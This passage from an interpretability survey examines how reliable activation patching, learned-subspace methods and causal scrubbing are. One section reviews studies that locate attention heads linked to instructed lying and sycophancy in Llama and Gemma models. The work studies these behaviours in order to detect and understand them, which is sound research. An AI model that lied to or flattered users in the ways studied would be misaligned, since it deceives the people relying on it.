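Similar choices affect tests of whole circuits. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested the Mary and John circuit. Wang and colleagues had kept the circuit intact, replaced the rest of the model's activations with averages, and recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. Other reasonable methods gave results above 100% or below 0%. These methods differed, for example, in whether they replaced whole heads or single connections, and in whether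 they used average activations or activations from one other prompt.

Even the order of averaging changes the percentage of the full model's logit difference that a circuit recovers. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit alone has 2 on both. Averaging the logit differences before dividing gives 2/2.5, or 80%. Computing a percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%.

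Sometimes no single method is correct. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer, built to run a known program, in which one connection carried only token positions. Setting the connection to zero broke the program, but replacing its value with the one from another prompt changed nothing, because positions are the same in every prompt. Whether the connection belongs to the circuit depends on whether tracking positions counts as part of the task.

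### Averages that hide part of the data

An explanation that matches the full model on average can still fail on many individual prompts, as Miller and colleagues found with the circuit. The circuit did systematically better when the sentence began "When John and Mary" than when it began "When Mary and John".

*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes a sparse-autoencoder feature that was involved only in sentences of the "When John and Mary" kind, although it had seemed important for the whole task. To illustrate with invented numbers, an effect of 0.6 on half the prompts and 0 on the other half averages 0.3, which looks like a moderate effect on every prompt. In a second case, steering a model on questions about gun rights smoothly raised the average probability of the intended answer, but a substantial share of the examples moved the opposite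 way.

Reporting the effect for each type of prompt would reveal such cases. As with the choice of layer for a probe, it's best to choose the types in advance.

### When different circuits do the same thing

Changing the prompts can change the circuit that a search returns even when the task stays the same. *Certified Circuits* (2026) warns that swapping in equivalent examples of a concept can produce a substantially different circuit. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) finds that the model itself uses distinct circuits for different sentence templates, and attributes the differences in circuits between phrasings to this.

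But two circuits that look different may do the same thing. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five models for a simple copying task, varying how common the tokens were in the training data. The circuits contained different connections, but those found with rare tokens also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the token groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating the search with equally common tokens also gave different circuits, so much of the variation came from the search.

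To check that their tests could detect a real difference in mechanism, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. The tests correctly found separate mechanisms. Researchers who get different results from two sets of prompts should therefore test the circuit found with each set on the other set before concluding that the mechanisms differ.

### Finding a location and changing the behaviour

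If patching finds where a model stores a fact, editing the model there should work best. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* with 652 facts that GPT-J gets right. They located each fact by causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject of a prompt and then restores the original activations a few layers at a time. They then edited various layers with a method called ROME to replace each fact with a false one.

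At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. Layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

ROME's edits nearly always worked, so there was little variation in success for tracing to predict. Success varied more when Hase and colleagues tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact, but tracing still explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. They suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that accumulates at others. On this view, tracing can correctly show where a fact normally passes through the model without predicting where an edit can change the answer.

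A successful edit is also weak evidence that a concept is located where the edit was made. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, used probes to choose 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads as the likely location of truthfulness. Adding a difference-of-means direction at these heads made answers more truthful than doing the same at random heads. But when they trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, random heads often worked just as well. They edited 24 random heads one at a time, and five matched the effect of fine-tuning the whole model. None of those five had high probe accuracy.

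A trained edit can add information to the model's activations that the model would never have put there. Whole-state patching is more constrained because it only copies activations that the model produced itself. Patching a learned subspace loosens that constraint somewhat.

### Patching between honest and lying prompts

Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, used patching to look for the parts of LLaMA-2-70b-chat responsible for lying. The model had to say whether simple statements were true or false, with a system prompt that made it either honest or dishonest. The two prompts differ in several ways:

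- The lying prompt demands wrong answers, while the honest one asks the model not to share false information.
- One describes the model as "incorrect, lying, and deceitful", the other as "helpful, respectful and honest".
- Only the honest prompt forbids harmful, racist, sexist or illegal content.
- If a question makes no sense, the honest prompt asks for an explanation and the lying prompt asks for a made-up answer.
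- The honest prompt is Llama 2's standard system prompt, whereas the lying prompt is not.

When the model follows both prompts, it also gives opposite answers to every statement.

Campbell and colleagues copied attention activations from the honest run into the lying run at the last 25 tokens. Patching layers 19 to 23 raised accuracy from 2% to 63%. They used 50 scientific statements to select 46 heads within these layers, less than 1% of the model's total. Patching only these heads raised accuracy on the full set of scientific facts to 83%, compared with 96% for the honest model. Copying the same heads' activations from the lying run into the honest run lowered its accuracy to 19.5%.

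This is good evidence that the 46 heads carry much of what makes the answers differ under these two prompts, but much weaker evidence that they represent lying. Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that the heads might carry the truth of the statement, an intention, or something more general such as the answer token.

They also patched the same heads under other instructions, which gives a hint. These results are for scientific facts, with the same opening to the model's reply each time.

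| Instruction | Correct before patching | Correct after patching |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in a lying manner | 2.5% | 88.1% |
| Answer in a deceptive manner | 8.2% | 88.7% |
| Answer in an inaccurate manner | 2.5% | 44.0% |
| Say "True" if the statement is false and "False" if it is true | 81.1% | 91.8% |

When told to be inaccurate, the model was just as wrong as when told to lie, but the patch repaired far fewer of its answers. The heads may therefore carry something specific to instructions that mention lying or deception. The evidence is weak because it comes from a single instruction, and the patch restored 73.6% when the reply opened differently. Telling the model to swap the two labels would have been the best control, since this would produce wrong answers without mentioning lying. But the model mostly ignored that instruction, which left little for the patch to restore.

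### How to separate lying from following an instruction

Patching between different statements would help identify what information the heads carry. Suppose the model is lying about a true statement, so its unpatched answer is "False". The researcher patches in the heads' activations from an honest run on another true statement, and then from an honest run on a false one.

| If the heads carry | Answer after patching from a true statement | Answer after patching from a false statement |
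|---|---|---|
| Whether to answer honestly | True | True |
| The final answer | True | False |
| Whether the statement is true | False | True |

In the last row, the model is still lying, but it receives the other statement's truth value and reverses it. Real heads may carry a mixture, which would give less clear-cut results.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses a related control in its patching experiments. It copies activations from a prompt with the same rule but different tokens, so any remaining effect can't depend on the particular tokens. It also patches an equal number of random heads outside the circuit, and attributes an effect to the circuit only if patching with the matched prompt has a larger effect than both controls.

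These controls still wouldn't separate lying from obeying an order to give wrong answers. That requires at least two more kinds of prompt. In one, the model swaps the labels as part of an agreed code, so it gives the "wrong" word without misleading anyone. In the other, the model lies without being told to, because the scenario gives it a reason. Heads that carry an intention to lie should matter for the uninstructed lie but not for the code, while heads that only carry out the instruction to reverse an answer should show the opposite pattern.

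### Later studies of lying

In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) compared plain questions with ones that began "Tell a lie". They set activations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to zero instead of patching them. Zeroing 12 of the model's 1,024 attention heads reduced lying to the rate of ordinary mistakes. The formatting tokens between the question and the reply were also important for lying but not for telling the truth, so the researchers concluded that the model uses these tokens specifically for lying.

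That conclusion goes too far, because only the lying prompts contained an extra instruction. The model might use the same tokens to combine a question with any unusual instruction, such as one to name a city that is not the capital. Huan and colleagues would have needed to compare lying with an honest task that also included such an instruction.

*Representations in Motion* (2026) also patched individual heads and found the largest effects on lying in layers 13 to 15. It then examined activations in scenarios that didn't instruct the model to lie. In one, a representative of a school that has cut its budget answers a prospective student's question about the quality of its courses. Patching between honest and dishonest versions of such scenarios would be a better test of lying, but some of the honest versions describe the model as honest, so the prompts would still differ in whether they mention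 honesty.

The most extensive comparison of contrasts comes from Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*. It covers twelve models and looks for the heads involved in sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's mistaken belief. Pandey ranked the heads by how much their output differed between contrast prompts, and used patching to check the ranking in models of up to 8 billion parameters. In Gemma-2-2B, the overlap with the top 15 sycophancy heads depended on the other contrast:

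| Other contrast | Heads shared with sycophancy |
|---|---|
| True and false statements | 13 of 15 |
| Factual questions that require judging correctness | 13 of 15 |
| The same kind of task without judging correctness | 5 of 15 |
| Instructions to lie and to be honest | 6 of 15 |

Pandey calls the contrast between true and false statements "factual lying", but defines lying as a signal that distinguishes true from false, with no claim about intent. The results fit this narrower meaning. The overlap between two tasks is large when both involve judging whether something is correct. In Gemma-2-2B, the overlap between instructed lying and sycophancy is hardly larger than for a task that doesn't involve correctness. In six other models, it ranged from 25% to 74%.

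Other evidence does link the tasks. Pandey also found that the effects of individual connections between heads were almost perfectly correlated across the three tasks, for the connections that all three shared. Switching off the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophantic answers from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging isolated facts stayed about the same (69% and 70%), so these heads affect whether the model gives in to the user. Agreement on matters of opinion involved many of the same heads, but their outputs pointed in a nearly perpendicular direction. Finding the same heads with two contrasts therefore doesn't show that they carry the same information in both.

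### Results that hold for their prompts

A defender of patching can reply that a result is sound if researchers limit their claim to the prompts they used. Heimersheim and Nanda likewise say that patching supports no claims about behaviour outside its prompt distribution. They recommend small differences between prompts for exploration, since these help narrow down what each component does. To confirm a hypothesis, they recommend a wide range of prompts that vary everything the proposed circuit is supposed to respond to.

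This is a good defence of what Campbell and colleagues measured. Whatever the 46 heads represent, copying them did make the model answer most scientific statements correctly despite an order to lie. The defence is weaker for the claim that the heads are responsible for lying. If that claim covers only the original prompts, it no longer has to hold for unprompted lies. But in those prompts the model lies exactly when it is ordered to give wrong answers, so the name "lying" fits the heads no better than "obeying an order to be wrong".

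## Learned subspaces can produce the expected effect

Whole-state patching copies every difference between two prompts that is encoded in the activation. Copying only the part that carries the expected concept would be more informative, but researchers have to find that part first. A popular approach is to train a direction until patching along it produces the output that the hypothesis predicts. But this selects the direction for success on the same test that is supposed to provide evidence for the hypothesis.

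### How distributed alignment search works

Call the prompt that receives the patch the base and the prompt that supplies it the source, with activations $h_b$ and $h_s$ at the chosen site. Patching along a direction $v$ of length 1 gives

$$h' = h_b + (v\cdot h_s - v\cdot h_b)\,v.$$

The activation takes the source's value along $v$ and keeps the base's value in every perpendicular direction.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns which directions to patch. For the Mary and John task, it works as follows:

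1. Write down an algorithm with an intermediate variable. Here, the algorithm first determines whether the repeated name was the first or the second of the two names, and then answers with the other one.
2. Choose a site in the model and the number of directions to patch.
3. Take a base prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and a source prompt, "When Alice and Bob went to the park, Alice gave a ball to". The repeated name comes second in the base and first in the source.
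4. Run the algorithm on the base, but with the variable set to its value from the source. The algorithm now treats the first name as the repeated one, so it answers "John". This is the predicted output.
5. Run the model on the base and patch the current directions from the source.
6. Adjust the directions by gradient descent to make "John" more probable. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, $-\log p(\text{John})$. The model's own weights stay fixed.
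7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 with many pairs of prompts, then test the directions on new pairs.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the patched model gives the algorithm's answer. At 100%, the algorithm correctly predicts the model's answer under every patch in the test.

### A direction that works through an unused path

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed with a tiny network how a patch can succeed for the wrong reason. The network takes a number $x$ and computes three hidden values,

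$$h_1 = x, \qquad h_2 = 0, \qquad h_3 = x,$$

and its output is $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The signal passes through $h_3$. The first value varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so Makelov and colleagues call it causally disconnected. They call the second one dormant, because it would affect the output if it changed, but it never does.

Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Their activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), and a patch that fully replaces the input should change the output from 1 to 5.

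| What the patch copies | Patched activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| $h_3$ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| $h_1$ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_2$ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_1$ and $h_2$ together | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch works as well as patching $h_3$, although it doesn't change $h_3$. The base and source differ by 4 in the disconnected value $h_1$, so their projections onto $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ differ by $4/\sqrt2$. Multiplying this difference by the direction gives $(2,2,0)$, which the patch adds to the base activation. This raises the dormant value $h_2$ by 2, and the output rises by 4 because it counts $h_2$ twice.

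Copying $h_1$ and $h_2$ together has no effect, even though the plane they span contains the direction that worked. Patching along the perpendicular direction in that plane, $(1,-1,0)/\sqrt2$, changes the activation to (3, −2, 1) and lowers the output by 4, to −3. When both directions are patched, this decrease cancels the increase of 4 from the direction that worked.

### The same effect in GPT-2

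Makelov and colleagues looked for such a case in a language model, GPT-2 small, using the Mary and John task. The S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on the position of the repeated name, and name movers in later layers use it. The MLP in layer 8 sits between them, but earlier work had found no significant role for it in the task. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction in this MLP's hidden activations and another in the residual stream after layer 8, both at the last token.

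They measured how much a patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, expressed as a logit difference. A reduction of 0% means no change, and 100% means the preference has disappeared. Above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name, which is the effect the patch is meant to have.

| What the patch copies | Reduction in logit difference | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
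| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part that the name movers don't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the model's preference for the correct answer, but patching just one direction within it removed nearly half of that preference. The MLP has 3,072 hidden values but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation are disconnected, meaning they have no effect on anything later. Removing the learned direction's component in those dimensions cut the direction's effect from 46.7% to 13.5%, as expected if it worked like the one in the tiny network.

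Overfitting is a poor explanation for the effect, because the test prompts used different names, objects, places and templates from the training prompts. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, they still found a direction, and its effect was stronger. The direction's existence evidently depends little on what this MLP has learned. They expect similar directions in most MLPs that lie between two components exchanging information through the residual stream.

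There is much better evidence that the model uses the residual-stream direction. It had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that the name movers' attention is most sensitive to, compared with about 0.03 for random directions, and the S-inhibition heads write to it. DAS can therefore find a direction that the model uses, but its score alone doesn't show that it has found one.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern with facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching a learned direction in an MLP could make the model output Rome as the Eiffel Tower's location, while patching the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect. They showed that in layers 20 to 35, edits made with ROME are nearly equivalent to interventions on a single direction, and that those interventions stop working when their disconnected part is removed. This could explain Hase and colleagues' finding that an edit can succeed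 at a layer where causal tracing doesn't locate the fact.

### Whether this is an illusion

Several researchers who developed DAS objected to the word "illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that these directions are facts about how networks work, and that interpretability methods should be able to discover them.

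Their first criticism concerns the test of removing the disconnected part. They apply it to $h_3$, the supposedly genuine direction in the tiny network. Only the component along (0, 2, 1) can affect the output, and patching with what remains of $h_3$ gives 20% of the original effect, so the test would reject it. The effect is this small because the remaining vector is shorter than length 1. Rescaling it restores the full effect, but the same is true of the misleading direction, $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, which keeps 40% without rescaling. The criticism is therefore sound for this network, because the test fails to pick out the misleading direction with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that rotating the hidden layer would swap the roles of the two directions. Their argument for GPT-2 depends on treating attention heads and MLPs as meaningful units, which rules out such a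 rotation across components.

Wu and colleagues also think the GPT-2 result is too weak to count as a discovery. The interchange accuracy is 4.2%, in a model that gets 91.6% of the original prompts right, and they have seen accuracies of around 85% in other work with DAS. They add that the logit difference can fall by a large percentage when the model's behaviour hardly changes. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50%, but the answer stays the same.

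That example doesn't describe GPT-2 well. Its average logit difference was about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1 for the correct name. A 46.7% reduction would lower those odds to about 6.5 to 1. Makelov and colleagues point out that three components with effects of this size would together reverse the answer. In a circuit that spreads a signal over several heads, a component can matter without changing any answers by itself.

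The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. Wu and colleagues note that each direction was trained and tested on a single pair of facts. Such a direction could simply produce the source's answer, and it probably wouldn't work for other facts.

When Wu and colleagues repeated the search in GPT-2 with DAS, they got an interchange accuracy of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, and concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about position. So neither side thinks that the model represents position there, but they disagree about whether a learned direction with a moderate effect should have misled anyone. Atticus Geiger, the first author of the original DAS paper, co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. In that version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) add that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits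 a small dataset.

### Maps that fit any algorithm to any network

Ordinary DAS can only rotate the activation space before it swaps some of the coordinates. A rotation may miss a variable that the model stores along a curve, which is a reason to allow more flexible transformations. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the transformations are unrestricted, a perfect score is not evidence that the model uses the variable.

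They call the transformation an alignment map. It must be invertible, so that one can transform an activation, swap part of the result and transform it back. The theorem says that any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network under five assumptions:

| Assumption | How realistic it is |
|---|---|
| The possible inputs are countable | True of text, since one can list all finite strings |
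| Different inputs produce different activations at every layer | Almost certain for a randomly initialised transformer with exact real numbers, and approximately true in practice |
| At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output | Can fail in theory, but seems to hold for language models |
| The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, for the algorithm's steps | Likely for large networks and reasonable algorithms |
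| The network solves the task | Usually true of networks that people study |

The proof relies, roughly, on each input having its own activation, so a sufficiently flexible map can identify the input, compute the algorithm's variables and put each one in a separate slot. After a swap, the inverse map can turn the new combination into an activation that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. The third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists. The map then computes the algorithm itself, whatever the network does internally. The same problem arises when a flexible probe learns a task itself.

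The theorem doesn't establish whether training would find such a map, so Sutter and colleagues tested this. In one task, a small network received two pairs of vectors and had to output true only when the vectors matched in both pairs or in neither. With rotations, the scores for two plausible algorithms dropped sharply in the third layer, which suggests that the relevant variables are easiest to find earlier. With flexible maps, the scores were nearly perfect in every layer. The most flexible maps scored over 80% even on networks with random weights.

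The results were more extreme on the Mary and John task, where flexible maps reached 100% on randomly initialised Pythia language models of every size tested, from 31 to 410 million parameters. These models can't do the task, so the problem occurs even when the theorem's fifth assumption doesn't hold. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a map with eight layers scored close to 100% throughout training. Scores with rotations followed the model's accuracy much more closely, although they sometimes exceeded it.

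This flexibility has practical limits. One algorithm for the equality task, which only copies the first vector, stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, probably because even the flexible maps were too small. More importantly, the maps for the Mary and John task did poorly on names that weren't in the training data, so testing on new names would have revealed this problem.

Restricting DAS to rotations and testing it on new names does not rule out the misleading direction in GPT-2's MLP, though both precautions seem reasonable. Ruling it out required a comparison with the whole activation.

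### When a part has more effect than the whole

Learned directions often change the output more than patching the whole state at the same site does, as in GPT-2's residual stream (140.7% against 123.6%). Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, show that this excess has a simpler explanation than the direction isolating the concept better.

Let $\Delta = h_s - h_b$ be the difference between the two activations, and let $w$ be the gradient of the output, which gives the change in output per unit change in each entry of the activation. Patching along a direction $d$ of length 1 adds $(d\cdot\Delta)\,d$ to the base activation. To first order, meaning that one treats the output as a linear function of the activation, the effect is

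$$e(d) = (w\cdot d)(d\cdot\Delta).$$

Summing these effects over a complete set of perpendicular directions gives $w\cdot\Delta$, the effect of patching the whole activation. So patching one direction can have a larger effect than patching the whole activation only if the other directions together have a negative effect.

In the tiny network, which is exactly linear, $\Delta = (4,0,4)$ and $w = (0,2,1)$:

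| Direction | $w\cdot d$ | $d\cdot\Delta$ | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ | $\sqrt2$ | $2\sqrt2$ | 4 |
| $(1,-1,0)/\sqrt2$ | $-\sqrt2$ | $2\sqrt2$ | −4 |
| $(0,0,1)$ | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Sum | | | 4 |

None of these directions exceeds the whole-state effect of 4, but others do. For a single pair of prompts, the largest possible effect is

$$\tfrac12\big(w\cdot\Delta + \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert\big),$$

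and the direction halfway between $w$ and $\Delta$ reaches it. Here that is ½(4 + 12.65), or about 8.3, more than twice the effect of replacing the entire input. An objective that always rewards a larger effect would select this direction over $h_3$.

The excess depends on the angle $\theta$ between $w$ and $\Delta$. When $w\cdot\Delta$ is positive, the ratio of the maximum to the whole-state effect is ½(1 + 1/cos θ). This ratio is 1 when the vectors point the same way and grows as they approach a right angle. On tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7° at the last activation before the output, which corresponds to a ratio of about 3.3. The angle, measured before any training, predicted the largest effect with a median error of 2.1% to 5.6%, depending on the model.

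### Changing only the objective

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this explanation on 90 tasks and 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. At the last activation before the output, whole-state patching has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole prompt. DAS trained with cross-entropy exceeded that effect in 1,103 of 1,168 task-model combinations. Its median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times as large, depending on the model.

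They then trained DAS from the same starting directions to minimize the squared difference between the patch's effect and the effect of replacing the prompt. The patch's effect was then typically within 3.0% of the whole-state effect. Since only the objective had changed, this is strong evidence that cross-entropy caused most of the excess.

The change of noun in some grammar tasks doesn't explain why DAS has a larger effect than whole-state patching. These tasks change both the noun and its number, for example from "minister" to "senators". If the new noun pushed the output the other way, whole-state patching would copy both changes while DAS would copy only the number, and the larger effect of DAS would be a sign of precision. But when Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the number, DAS still had a larger effect than whole-state patching in all 84 combinations of task and model. Changing only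 the noun had an average effect of zero. These tests can't separate grammatical number from some other property of plural words.

At sites inside the network, whole-state patching usually produces only part of the prompt's total effect. Across six smaller models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. At 4,300 sites, DAS changed the output even though whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, alone or together with a second site. Most of these changes were small, with a median of 4% of the prompt's total effect.

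Using the prompt's total effect as the target for the squared error did not remove the excess inside the network, because most sites don't carry the whole effect. Using the site's own whole-state effect as the target brought the results close to that value.

An excess can also arise without training. Tanyel and Ayvaz added up the effects of patching at all the sites, leaving out the Mary and John task. Patching along the difference of means gave 0.88 times the total for whole-state patching, and the gradient direction gave 0.93 times, but the direction halfway between them gave 2.11 times. This favours the difference of means as a patching direction, at least when the aim is to measure how large an effect the model itself produces.

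Much of the extra effect inside the network passes through attention. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, one prompt was a film review ending "I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is". Patching the whole activation of "cherished" at layer 10 had 9% of the effect of switching the entire review, while patching only the direction learned by DAS had 86%. The learned patch made the last word attend more to "cherished". When Tanyel and Ayvaz held attention fixed at its original values, the effect of the learned patch dropped to about 9%.

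The excess can also distort comparisons between methods. On CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 grammar tasks, the published scores for DAS are typically two to three times those for whole-state patching. The benchmark's code mixed up token positions in 19 of the tasks, but DAS also usually or always scored higher on the other ten. Arora and colleagues, who created CausalGym, had already noticed that DAS finds effects in untrained models. When they subtracted the score on a control task with arbitrary labels, DAS did no better than whole-state patching on the median task at seven of nine model sizes.

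A sentiment direction in Pythia-1.4b had a published score of 109.8%, at a site where whole-state patching scores exactly 100%. Tanyel and Ayvaz got 114.7% when they repeated the experiment, with a 95% interval from 85.0% to 137.4%. That interval includes 100%, so the apparent excess could be noise.

Interchange accuracy can hide an excess, because it stops rising once every answer is correct. Two directions could both score 100% even if one moved the output three times as far as the other.

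### A check for learned effects

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps for reporting a learned effect:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same site, with a confidence interval. Inside the network, also measure what the site adds when patched together with one other part of the prompt at the same layer, and use the larger effect as the reference.
2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the choice of direction and don't count it as further evidence about the site.
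3. If the reference isn't clearly above zero but the learned effect is, don't conclude that the network uses the site.

They also recommend repeating the learned patch with attention held fixed. Applied to the film review, which begins "I thought this movie was sweet", the check gives these results, with effects as multiples of the effect of switching the whole review:

| Site | DAS | Whole-state reference | Ratio | DAS with attention fixed |
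|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 0.09 |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | About 0 | – | 0.01 |
| Last activation before the output | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

A map based only on DAS would make "cherished" at layer 10 look more important than "sweet" at layer 8, but the reference gives the opposite order. A ratio below 1 is not a concern, because a site may have more effect when combined with another.

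The check would have flagged the direction in GPT-2's MLP, where the learned effect was 46.7% and the whole-state effect was −8%. But it measures only the size of an effect. In the tiny network, the misleading direction has the same effect as the whole activation, so its ratio is 1 and it passes. The residual-stream direction in GPT-2 has a ratio of about 1.14, even though independent evidence suggests that the model uses it. Showing that a direction is the right one therefore requires other evidence, such as which heads write to it and which read it.

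## Tests that an expected concept could fail

A learned direction can pass Tanyel and Ayvaz's whole-state check and still represent the wrong concept. To test a named concept fairly, researchers have to make a prediction that a rival explanation contradicts, and make it before they see the result. Crossed designs provide such a test for probes, and patching experiments can provide one too.

### A concept that passed and one that failed

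In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested two human descriptions of how a model might solve a task. One was the hypothesis that a model answering a multiple-choice question first works out the position of the right option and then looks up its letter.

Suppose the base question labels its options A to D, and the source question labels its options P to S, of which the second, Q, is correct. The researcher patches some directions from the source into the base. If the directions carry the position, the model should answer B, but if they carry the letter, it should answer Q. With directions from DAS, Gemma 2 2B gave the answer predicted by the position hypothesis in 93% of cases at the best layer, and Llama 3.1 8B did so in 91%.

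The other description was the schoolbook method of addition, which carries a 1 when the last digits add up to ten or more. For 17 + 25, a model that works this way stores a carry of 1. Replacing it with the carry from 30 + 47, which is 0, should change the answer from 42 to 32. At the best layer, DAS produced the predicted answer in only 35% of cases for Gemma, which is chance level. For Llama it did so in 65% of cases, although Llama gets 96% of such sums right.

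The test could have supported the idea that the models carry, but it did not. The models may add in some other way, or, as Mueller and colleagues point out, they may store the carry in a form that no linear subspace can isolate. The linear probe for black and white discs in Othello-GPT did badly for a similar reason.

### Causal scrubbing

These experiments test one variable at a time. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes an algorithm for testing a whole explanation at once. The explanation must specify which parts of the model matter, what each one represents, and which parts feed into which. If the explanation is correct, replacing everything it implies is irrelevant should not harm the model's performance.

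Take a small network whose input is three numbers. The hypothesis is that unit A represents whether the first number is above 3, unit B whether the second is, and unit D whether at least one of them is. A third unit, C, also feeds into D but supposedly doesn't matter. The algorithm works backwards from the output:

1. Pick a random input, such as (5, 6, 7), and note the correct label.
2. The hypothesis implies that only D's meaning matters for the output. Pick another input with the same value for D, such as (8, 0, 4).
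3. To compute D for this input, take A from any input whose first number is above 3, and B from any input whose second number is not. Take C from a completely random input.
4. Do the same one level down. Only the first number should matter to A, so draw the other two numbers that feed into A from a random input.
5. Run the network on this patchwork of activations and record the loss.
6. Repeat many times and average.

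Redwood Research expresses the result as a share of the original performance:

$$\text{recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{model}}},$$

where $L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss after shuffling the labels. A correct and complete explanation should recover about 100%.

The method rejected an explanation that many people expected to be right. If a text contains "AB" and later "A", an attention head called an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "B" next. The simple account is that the head attends to an earlier token that follows a copy of the current one. In a two-layer model, this account recovered only 35% of the performance. A revised account, in which the head compares runs of three tokens, among other changes, recovered 86%.

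For a model that checks whether brackets balance, three claims about its attention heads recovered 72% when tested together, and leaving out one of the more detailed claims raised this to 84% or 88%. More specific explanations permit more replacements and so have more chances to fail, which makes it hard to compare the scores of a vague explanation and a precise one. An explanation in which every detail of the input matters would permit no replacements and would recover 100%.

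### What causal scrubbing can miss

Causal scrubbing can't separate two features that always occur together in the dataset, which is its worst limitation as a test of named concepts. If deception and role-play always coincide, the hypotheses "this head detects deception" and "this head detects role-play" permit exactly the same replacements, so they get the same score. Causal scrubbing therefore needs a crossed dataset, where each feature also appears without the other, as much as a probe does.

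The test can also accept a false explanation because it measures only the loss. Suppose the right answer is always 12, and a model answers 10 to questions in English and 14 to questions in French, so its error is always 2. A researcher who hypothesizes that language is irrelevant can swap activations between English and French questions. The swaps change many of the answers, but the error stays at 2, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. Comparing the model's answers before and after the swaps would expose the mistake.

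Redwood Research gives a more realistic case. Some heads counteract a rule of thumb that doesn't always apply, like the two heads in GPT-2 that make the correct name less likely in the Mary and John task. On data where the rule always works, these heads only hurt performance. An explanation that leaves them out can look complete because scrubbing them improves performance, which offsets other losses.

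In practice, the algorithm also can't test a claim about a combination that occurs just once in the data, because it only swaps activations between inputs with exactly the same value of the supposed feature.

Few researchers adopted the method. Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop it, later said this was because it is somewhat awkward to implement and makes explanations look bad, which Shlegeris thinks is accurate. Shlegeris also doubted that anyone had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a realistic model, and recommended judging techniques by their performance on practical tasks instead. That is good advice for evaluating a monitor, but performance on a practical task doesn't settle whether a direction represents the concept it is named after.

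### Formal tests of circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three informal expectations about circuits into statistical tests:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit alone should do better than the full model on about as many examples as it does worse. The test allows anything between 40% and 60%.
- **Independence.** After removing the circuit, the score of what remains should be statistically independent of the full model's score. Otherwise the rest of the model still holds information about the task.
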